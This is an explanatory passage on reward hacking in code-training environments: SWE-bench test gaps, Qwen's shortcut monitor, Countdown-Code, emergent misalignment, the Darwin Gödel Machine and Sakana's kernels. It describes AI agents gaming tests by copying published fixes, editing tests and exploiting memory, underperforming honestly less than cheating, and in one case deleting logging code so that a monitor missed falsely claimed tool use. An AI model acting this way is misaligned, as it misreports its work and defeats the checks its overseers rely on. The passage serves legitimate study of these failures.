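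Estimates of how often tests accept wrong patches (changes to the code) depend on whether a model is trying to find such patches and how capable it is. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked AI models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving them. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found a passing patch that behaved differently from the official fix for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Wrong patches were much less common when an agent was trying to solve its tasks. In a sample of 873 such patches from one training set, a model reviewer judged 6.9% wrong. Tests can therefore have a low error rate in ordinary attempts and still have many gaps that a stronger model could find.

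Repairing the tests is difficult too. When Rajan had a model write tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the official fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The project's developers found that new tests for 53 tasks were tied to details of the official fix, and revised or removed them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the maintainers of another benchmark repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan puts that work at 404 engineer-hours, but found that wrong patches still passed for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

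### Generating better tests

Test suites for programming contests are easier to repair because the problem statement defines the valid inputs and a known correct solution can supply the outputs. In *Themis* (2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues use both to generate tests automatically. A language model first writes a validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's limits. The model then writes a second program that generates ordinary inputs, extreme ones such as the largest permitted list, and complex ones meant to expose slow or faulty solutions. The validator discards invalid inputs, and the known solution computes the correct output for the rest.

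Running every test on every rollout would take a lot of compute, so Themis selects a smaller set. Language models of different sizes write faulty solutions to imitate programmers of different skill. Themis keeps tests that expose these solutions, along with some of the longest and shortest inputs. This cuts the suites to roughly a fifth of their size, or about 20 tests per problem. Ye and colleagues also tried choosing tests by code coverage, but it worked poorly on contest problems.

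When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programs, the full suites caught 95.6% of faulty solutions, the reduced suites 94.7% and the original tests 89.3%. These figures may be too favorable, because the same method produced both the faulty solutions used to select the tests and those used to score them. The training results are a more independent check. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model solved 15.9% of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 18.7% after training with the original tests and 20.1% after training with those from Themis.

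Ye and colleagues also trained the same model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a collection of machine-generated tasks. The tests accepted so many wrong programs that rewards quickly rose towards 1 and the model learned little. Its average score across benchmarks fell slightly, from 57.2 to 56.7. After the researchers removed easy or poorly tested problems and added tests from Themis, training raised the average to 58.8.

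### Proof in place of tests

A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, for every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports training models with such verifiers as the source of reward. Most of the experiments used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

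One example is a function that searches a list for a number x and returns a position i. Under the specification, i must be between 0 and the length of the list, no item before position i can equal x, and the item at position i must equal x unless i is the length of the list. The program checks the items in order, starting at position 0. To make the proof possible, the model must also supply a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. Here the key invariant is that no item before position i equals x.

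At the start i is 0, so there are no earlier items and the invariant is true. If it is true at position i and the item there is not x, it is still true at position i + 1. If the item is x, the function returns i and meets the specification. If the search reaches the end, no item equals x, and the function correctly returns the length of the list. The argument does not depend on a particular list, so it holds for every list.

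Using a verifier's pass-or-fail result as the reward has two weaknesses. On hard tasks nearly every attempt fails, so the model can't learn which attempts were better. The model can also make the proof easier by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit between 0 and 1 for the required steps that the verifier can prove, and add a bonus of 2 for a complete proof. An audit removes the bonus and subtracts 1 if the model has changed the specification or 3 if it has assumed a result, so cheating scores lower than a legitimate partial proof.

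On DafnyBench, a collection of programs with human-written specifications, the model had to write both the program and its proof. Training with partial credit raised its success rate on tasks kept out of training from 66.1% to 93.5%, while with a pass-or-fail reward it reached only 71.0%. The 93.5% includes help from a second model trained to write proofs; without it, the figure was 88.7%. Partial credit helped much less when the model only had to complete the proof of a given program, where the success rate was 76.7% with partial credit and 75.2% with a pass-or-fail reward. Ma and colleagues report the best version of the model from each run, chosen on the same tasks used for scoring, which may slightly inflate the results.

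A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If the specification for leap years required true exactly when a year is divisible by 4, a verifier would certify the wrong program at the start of this section as correct for every year. If a specification for sorting required only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. Ma and colleagues' audit stops the policy from changing a specification but cannot detect omissions in the original. Faulty specifications are common in collections of formal problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

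A specification may also describe something other than the program that people will use. In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the model had to repair a real Python project and prove the correctness of a separate, simplified program that captured the required behaviour. After training, 88.1% of the proofs succeeded, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the hidden tests. The proofs covered only the simplified programs, so the repairs still needed tests.

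## Qwen's coding agents: passing the tests without solving the task

A test suite checks only the finished code, so an agent can pass every test by copying the official fix from the web. Rewarding that pass trains the agent to look up answers, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's June 2026 study of rewards for coding agents, examined this problem. When the team trained one agent on tests alone, about four in ten of its passes on standard benchmarks involved a suspected shortcut.

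### Tasks made from finished repairs

The team builds its tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. It uses accepted requests that link to a description of the problem. Software separates the repair from the accompanying tests and restores the project to its earlier, faulty state. A task enters training only if the tests fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one.

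This requirement ensures that the tests distinguish the two versions, but the tests may still not match the description. One task's entire description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required an operator it didn't mention. Another description sent the reader to a private Slack channel. In a third task, the agent had to repair a failing import, but the tests checked unrelated plasma-physics calculations, so an agent could pass without fixing anything. A fourth task's tests accepted only a message that reproduced the original programmer's typo.

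Qwen screens for such tasks with a judge, a language-model agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It assesses whether the task description is clear enough and whether the tests check what it asks for. Qwen compared several versions of the judge with human annotators using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The judges scored 91 to 95% on clarity but only 75 to 81% on whether the tests matched the description, because that verdict requires working out from the code what the tests cover.

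Bad tasks were much more common among the tasks a model never solved than among the ones it solved often. A developer who keeps the hardest tasks for a stronger model will therefore also keep many broken ones. Training on the screened tasks improved results on two benchmarks and barely changed them on a third.

### Seven kinds of shortcut

Qwen had already closed some obvious leaks. It removed later changes from each project's history, since these may contain the repair, and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. An automated review of attempts by Qwen-Turbo, an internal model, still found seven kinds of suspicious behaviour:

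| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the repair | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Basing the repair on guesses about the grading | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up outside information about the repair | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the published repair itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
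| Altering the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Of all attempts, 60.0% passed. Only the two behaviours that involve finding the answer elsewhere were associated with above-average pass rates, and the difference was much larger for retrieving the repair itself. Qwen concludes that closing the leaks had made the other five behaviours less useful.

Another possible explanation is that agents turn to shortcuts mainly when they are stuck on hard tasks, which they fail more often anyway. The table compares attempts across different tasks, so it cannot separate the effect of a shortcut from the effect of task difficulty. If agents looked for published repairs mostly on hard tasks, the true advantage of finding one would be larger than 12 points.

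### A monitor in the training loop

Qwen's remedy is a monitor that examines the whole attempt, including commands, network access, opened files and the final change to the code. It compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. When it finds a match, the training program penalizes individual tokens instead of the whole attempt. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent reads recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any new recurring shortcut to the list.

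The team tested the trained models on three versions of SWE-bench. It calls a pass "clean" if the monitor did not flag the attempt. The first three rows below are Qwen's averages, and the last two follow from them:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the monitor flagged | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Flagged attempts that passed, as a share of all attempts | 28.57% | 0.56% |
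| Clean passes, as a share of all attempts | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Pass rate among unflagged attempts | 64.6% | 61.3% |

The monitor almost eliminated the flagged behaviour, and clean passes rose by half. But the total pass rate, the only thing an ordinary test-based reward measures, fell by nearly 8 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model that cheated. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while clean passes dropped sharply.

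It is harder to tell whether the monitored model became better at repairing software. Among unflagged attempts, it passed slightly less often than the unmonitored model. This comparison may be unfair to the monitored model, because the other model may have taken shortcuts on the hardest tasks, leaving mostly easier ones among its unflagged attempts. But the rise from 40% to 61% could come largely from tasks where the model used to take a shortcut and now passes without one, and it may always have been able to solve some of them.

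The same monitor penalises shortcuts during training and decides which passes count as clean. A pass that uses an unlisted shortcut goes unpenalised and counts as clean, so training could raise the score by replacing listed shortcuts with unlisted ones. Regular updates to the list reduce this risk, but only for shortcuts that the reviewing agent detects. The monitor may also penalise legitimate work. The review's examples of altering the tests include an agent that wrote a separate test file to reproduce a bug, which programmers do routinely.

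A repair can pass the tests without cheating and still be wrong, like many of the passing repairs in Zhang and colleagues' audit, and a monitor of behaviour would not detect the error. One way to measure ability more directly would be to block every known way of getting the answer without solving the task, test both models under the same conditions, and have someone who did not build the monitor check a sample of the repairs. Qwen blocked network access when testing models in another experiment in the same study.

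### When tests cannot cover the task

The study's other experiments cover tasks that are difficult to test automatically. For web pages, Qwen first used a language model that scored screenshots and source code against a checklist. The policy learned to write increasingly long code, which raised the score without improving the page. A second judge clicked and filled in forms on the page in a browser, then scored what happened. Training with this judge gave better results, and the code stayed about the same length.

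An agent scored whole programs written from a description by inspecting the code and testing it. Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it, fixed faults before scoring the program, or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four programs on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. Adding still more rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

Qwen also trained on the reactions of its company's engineers to a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0% of their messages expressed dissatisfaction and only 3.5% expressed approval, since satisfied users usually move on to the next request. A model trained using these reactions scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained only to imitate the same conversations. The reactions reflect what users want more closely than any test suite does, but they come from people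 doing real work, so a developer cannot produce millions of them on demand.

### How a model learns the habit

In software repair, checking whether a passing attempt solved the task can require an expert. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment in which a program can check this exactly. The model receives some numbers and must combine all of them by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test.

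The training reward is 1 if the test passes. A separate check applies the original numbers, target and rules to the answer, and the researchers never use it as a reward in the main experiments. Any attempt that passes the test but fails the separate check is a cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then added a common preparatory step, having models first imitate worked examples from a stronger model. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked to. After imitating the examples, models that had not cheated before began to do so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated in 96.3% of its attempts.

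The few cheats caused this change. When the researchers removed them and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any version. But 1% was not enough to make every model cheat often. After the same preparation, Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and several smaller models cheated much less than Qwen2.5-7B. In a further test with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues changed only the proportion of cheats. At 5%, three small models all learned to cheat, though more slowly than at 10% or 20%.

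The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, nearly always altered the test, while a smaller model that discovered cheating by itself changed the target to a number it could reach. The cheating then carried over in a different form to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% after, according to an AI monitor whose verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones. After training, the cheating programs typically stored the answers to the visible tests.

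Khalifa and colleagues also tried to stop the cheating during reinforcement learning. A strict instruction not to touch the tests stopped it, but the model also stopped solving puzzles. Penalties worked better. An honest solution received a reward of 1, a cheat between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the penalty, and a failure 0. Cheating became much less common even though it was still rewarded more than failure, and the model kept improving at the real task. With larger penalties, the share of cheats on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Every cheat in this environment changes a file that should stay the same, so comparing files can detect it. Qwen's monitor has to detect cheating from a long record of ordinary commands, which is much harder.

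### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding tests. The models cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Anthropic had told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training data, and then trained it on coding tasks where those methods worked. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with open models.

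One remedy was to describe cheating as acceptable in the training instructions. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the other misbehaviour. This suggests that whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour depends on what the model associates with cheating, as well as on the act itself.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found cheating much easier to reproduce than its spread to other misbehaviour. In one test, a model could expand its own role at a trading firm by framing a human colleague for a violation. A small Olmo model did so in 65% of trials, but its misbehaviour rate averaged 12.8% across six tests, and a control model trained without working cheats also got slightly worse. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misbehaviour when it learned about the cheats from its instructions, and it never started cheating when it learned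 about them only from documents.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that misbehaviour spread beyond cheating more clearly in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt, and their misbehaviour scores had risen. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from this remedy, so its effect may depend on the model or the training.

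Jose and Stastny then tried to change the model's attitude to cheating in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented it as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of cheating and defended that view in debate. Yet once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how training on a faulty reward would affect it.

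### What a theorem says about proxies

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

Suppose every attempt ends in an honest repair, a shortcut or a failure. The tests score these outcomes 1, 1 and 0, but their true values are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose also that there are only three agents, one that always makes an honest repair, one that always takes a shortcut and one that always fails. The tests are unhackable for this set of agents because switching to an agent with a higher test score never lowers the true value.

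Real policies choose with some randomness. An agent that repairs half the time and otherwise fails scores 0.5 on both the tests and the true reward. Another that repairs 40% of the time and takes a shortcut the other 60% scores 1.0 on the tests but has a true reward of 0.4. Moving from the first agent to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the same tests are now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if all such random policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because an expected reward changes linearly with the probabilities. In the example, every mixture of the three outcomes is a point in a triangle. Mixtures with equal average test scores lie on parallel lines, and so do mixtures with equal average true value. If the two sets of lines run at different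 angles, moving in some direction across the triangle raises the average test score and lowers the average true value.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not whether training will find it, how long that would take or how much true reward would be lost. It also does not apply when the policies are deterministic or finite in number, because useful unhackable proxies always exist in those cases. The Qwen team cites the paper to support its view that sustained training makes reward hacking inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

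*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too strict to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) puts the condition formally, hacking occurs if

J(policy that maximises the proxy) < J(starting policy),

where J here is the expected true reward. By this standard a model that takes some shortcuts but still solves more tasks than before is not a case of reward hacking. The Countdown models that gave up correct solutions in favour of cheating come much closer to one.

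### Whether a defence can last

The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy becomes more capable, so developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model. The strongest evidence against this view comes from *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very large programming tasks, such as writing a C compiler in Rust. A human expert would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each task, and the agents had 2 to 10 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software tried every task five times, for a total of 1,300 attempts. No combination had a solve rate as high as 30%.

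The researchers used a language model to help audit every attempt for cheating. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, and in 10.2%, or 132 attempts, it submitted work that clearly bypassed the check. None of the 132 earned a reward. GPT-5.5's submissions contained a bypass in 26.0% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had an agent search for ways to cheat, and they repaired any gap it found. While the coding agents worked, controls limited network access on some tasks and scanned for forbidden shortcuts. Hidden tests and audits then checked the result. For some tasks, an agent also operated the finished program as a user would, and an attempt had to pass both the tests and this agent's check.

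This is a good result, but it does not refute Qwen's claim. The benchmark tested finished models without training them on the outcomes, so no model could learn from thousands of failed bypasses. The audit also found only cheats that left a trace or set off an alarm. A bypass that evaded both the checks and the audit would have counted as an honest success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

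Zero successes in 132 bypasses also doesn't rule out rare ones. If the bypasses were independent, the result would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.2% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1% and a tenth of attempts contained a bypass, a training run as long as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million attempts, would reward about 5,300 bypasses even before training made them more common.

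Qwen's own experiment also does not show how long a fixed monitor would have kept working, because it compared a monitor that the team kept updating with no monitor at all. Rajan's results with SWE-bench tests are more direct evidence for the claim, since a newer model found wrong repairs that passed the tests for more than twice as many tasks as an older one did. Other developers also treat defence as continuing work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another family of models, describes an agent that searched the training tasks for weaknesses. The developers fixed the weaknesses it found and ran it again until it could no longer cheat on any task, but they still audited the main model's behaviour throughout training.

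For some tasks the claim is too strong. The true check in Countdown-Code covers both of the puzzle's requirements, that the expression equals the target and that it uses each number once. If that check has no bugs and the model can't alter it, a more capable model can earn the reward only by solving the puzzle. People who request repairs to real software seldom state everything they want, so a capable model has more opportunities to find something that a fixed set of tests doesn't cover.

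## AlphaEvolve and other programs that improve programs

When a program can score solutions without human help, its scores can go straight back to the model that wrote the solutions. The model proposes a change, the scoring program tests it, and the best versions go back to the model for its next round of proposals. This loop runs as fast as the scoring allows. If the program being improved also helps build or run AI models, each gain can improve later rounds or reduce the compute they need.

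Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop of this kind that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini language models.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a scoring function. The starting program may be crude, but it must run. Comments in the program mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The scoring function returns one or more numbers, and higher is better. For example, if the user wanted to find large networks with a certain property, the scoring function would run the program to get a network, check that it has the property and return its size.

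In each round, AlphaEvolve picks one program to improve from a database of earlier programs and their scores, picks a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt. A Gemini model responds with passages of code to replace and their replacements. In one example from the paper, the program trains an image classifier to 86.2% accuracy, and the model proposes a larger network and a different training method. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and scores the new program, often on easy cases first so that bad programs use little computing time. It then adds promising programs to the database.

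AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals and can change hundreds of lines of code, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions and could improve only 10 to 20 lines. Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer proposals, it can check each one for much longer, using up to about 100 hours of computing. On GPUs at $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, a 100-hour check would cost $200. At $200 each, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rewards would have cost over a billion dollars.

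### A matrix product and a faster training run

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The method also works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Using his method on 4 × 4 matrices split into 2 × 2 blocks, and again to multiply the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

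A program can check such a method completely. The method adds up entries of each matrix in various combinations, multiplies 48 pairs of these sums, and combines the products into the 16 entries of the answer. Expanding the formulas gives 4,096 coefficients (16 × 16 × 16), one for each choice of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second, and an entry of the answer. If all of them match the definition of matrix multiplication, the method is right for every pair of matrices, which unit tests on sample matrices could not establish.

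AlphaEvolve improved a search program, which then found the method that uses 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2025) says the improvement took 15 mutations, which changed parts of the search such as its starting values and the quantity it minimised.

For larger matrices, the method can treat blocks of numbers as single entries and multiply those blocks in the same way. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels of this repetition, so the method uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's (1 − (48/49)^5). But the number of multiplications is still a proxy for speed. Additions and moving data also take time, so a method with fewer multiplications can run more slowly on a real computer.

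Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

For one engineering problem, Novikov and colleagues measured speed directly. Training Gemini relies on kernels, small programs that carry out basic operations on the processors. AlphaEvolve improved the rule these kernels use to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. The researchers report that the kernels ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, so it helped speed up the training of the model it depends on.

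One such gain can add only a little to the loop. If a 23% speed-up saves 1% of the total training time, the kernels originally took only about 5% of it. A second improvement of the same size would save about 0.8%, and even infinitely fast kernels would save only about 5%. To keep speeding up training, the loop would have to keep finding other parts to improve.

Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

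### Searching with a model and training it

Gemini's weights stay the same during an AlphaEvolve run. Only the database of programs improves, so a run on a new problem starts with the same model. Training with rewards, as in DeepSeek-R1, discards the programs and keeps the changed weights, which can help the model with other problems.

Errors in the check also affect search and training differently. In training, one false positive among millions of rollouts has little effect on the weights. A search selects for the highest score, so a single false positive can determine the result. If a faulty scoring function gives one proposal in a thousand an undeserved record score, the chance of at least one false record in a run of 5,000 proposals is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%, and later rounds may build on it. But a search ends with a program that people can read and test again. A bad habit that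 a model learns in training is harder to find and may carry over to other tasks, as cheating did in the Countdown experiments.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that improves its own code while the model's weights stay fixed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so this agent tests each change on coding benchmarks instead.

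The system begins with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it chooses an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version tries 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

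After 80 rounds, the best agent could view selected lines of a file, replace specific pieces of text, make several attempts at a task and use another model to choose among them. It did better than the first agent in several settings:

| Benchmark and model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, same model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
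| SWE-bench Verified, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains with other models and on the other benchmark are good evidence that the agent had not merely adapted to the tasks used to select it. But selection did inflate some scores. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, compared with 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks also favours agents that got lucky on them. The SWE-bench results come from subsets of at most 200 tasks, so they may have the same bias.

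The system did better when the agent rewrote itself. In a comparison run where the first agent made all the changes and never benefited from them, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. A run that kept no archive and always built on the latest version also did worse. A single run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Most of the process was automatic, but people had chosen the benchmarks and the rule for selecting agents.

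In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, such as claiming to have run tests and inventing the output. The check looked for special markers that the agent's code wrote into the log around tool use. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers, so the check could no longer detect invented tool use and gave the agent a high score, although the problem remained. The researchers found the change by inspecting the agent's code, since the archive recorded every modification.

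The agent could not access the scoring program, but that program relied on evidence from code the agent could edit. Protecting the verifier is therefore not enough if the agent can alter the verifier's inputs.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that extend this idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also evaluates an agent by its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other new systems can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. This gives the search more freedom but makes it more important to keep the check and its evidence outside the editable code.

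### Models that set their own tasks

Developers have to keep finding harder training tasks as a model improves, but in *Absolute Zero* (2025) the model writes them itself. It proposes a short Python program and an input, and a code runner executes the program to find the output. The model then tries to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two.

Suppose the program reverses a list and then removes the first item, so the input [3, 1, 2] gives the output [1, 3]. Given the program, the model may have to predict the output from the input, or find an input that produces the output. It may also have to write a program that fits several input-output examples. The code runner can check each kind of answer, so nobody needs to supply a solution.

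The same model proposes and solves the tasks, and rewards for both roles update its weights. An answer receives 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. A proposed task receives a higher reward the less often the model solves it, but 0 if the model never does. For example, if the model solves a task in two of eight attempts, the proposal receives 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. This scoring favors tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

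A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model trained this way gained about 5 points on coding benchmarks and 15 on mathematics. Similar models in the comparison had learned from 2,000 to 484,000 prepared problems. But the starting model had learned from a huge amount of human writing and code, so the method removes the need for prepared problems only in the last stage of training.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies the idea to real software. One model introduces bugs into a project and then tries to repair them, and a failed repair can become the starting point for a harder bug. When simply asked for bugs, the model mostly made superficial one-line changes, so the researchers had to design better instructions. The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Training the model only to repair bugs saved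 from earlier rounds worked less well than having it continue to create new ones.

The model can produce many more tasks than people could, but a bug is useful here only if it makes a test fail. The model therefore gets no practice with bugs that the tests do not detect.

### Speed-ups that were not real

A program's running time can be measured, like the force that breaks a metal bar. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster kernels for Nvidia GPUs. It generated many versions, kept a record of the best and combined their ideas. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones.

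Users soon found that some of these results were false. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana apologised and explained that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company's statement appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

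Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised benchmark for GPU programs (kernels), describes one trick of this kind. The evaluation first runs a trusted program and leaves its answer in memory. The new kernel does nothing, but its output points to the same part of memory, so the evaluation finds the right answer there. Even an accurate clock is then timing a program that did no work. Other kernels call an existing library instead of doing the calculation themselves, or contain new code that never runs.

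So a speed test needs reliable checks of both the answer and the time. Clearing the memory before each run would stop this trick, and physical limits can expose others. To add two lists of a billion numbers, at four bytes each, the processor must read 8 billion bytes and write 4 billion. If its memory can move 3 trillion bytes a second, this takes at least 4 milliseconds, so a measured time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong, whatever the cause.

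Sakana says it has made its evaluation more robust. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of optimisation runs, uses a more general safeguard. The agents improve their code on one set of tasks, and the researchers also score the code on a hidden set. If only the score on the visible set rises, the agents have probably exploited that proxy. AlphaEvolve had less opportunity to exploit its evaluation when it optimised kernels, because it changed how the work was divided and left the calculation itself unchanged.

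### AI-assisted research in late 2026

AI companies now use their models throughout the research that produces the next ones. People have a larger role in this process than in AlphaEvolve's loop, since they still choose many of the experiments and decide what to do with the results. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tries to measure how much this use of models speeds up progress. METR had staff working at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks.

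METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

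The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. It also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration a more likely explanation.

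The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. METR had ruled out training compute, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

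software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress. If only labour increased, it would have to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, to double progress. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more compute, so some of the acceleration may come from the added compute.

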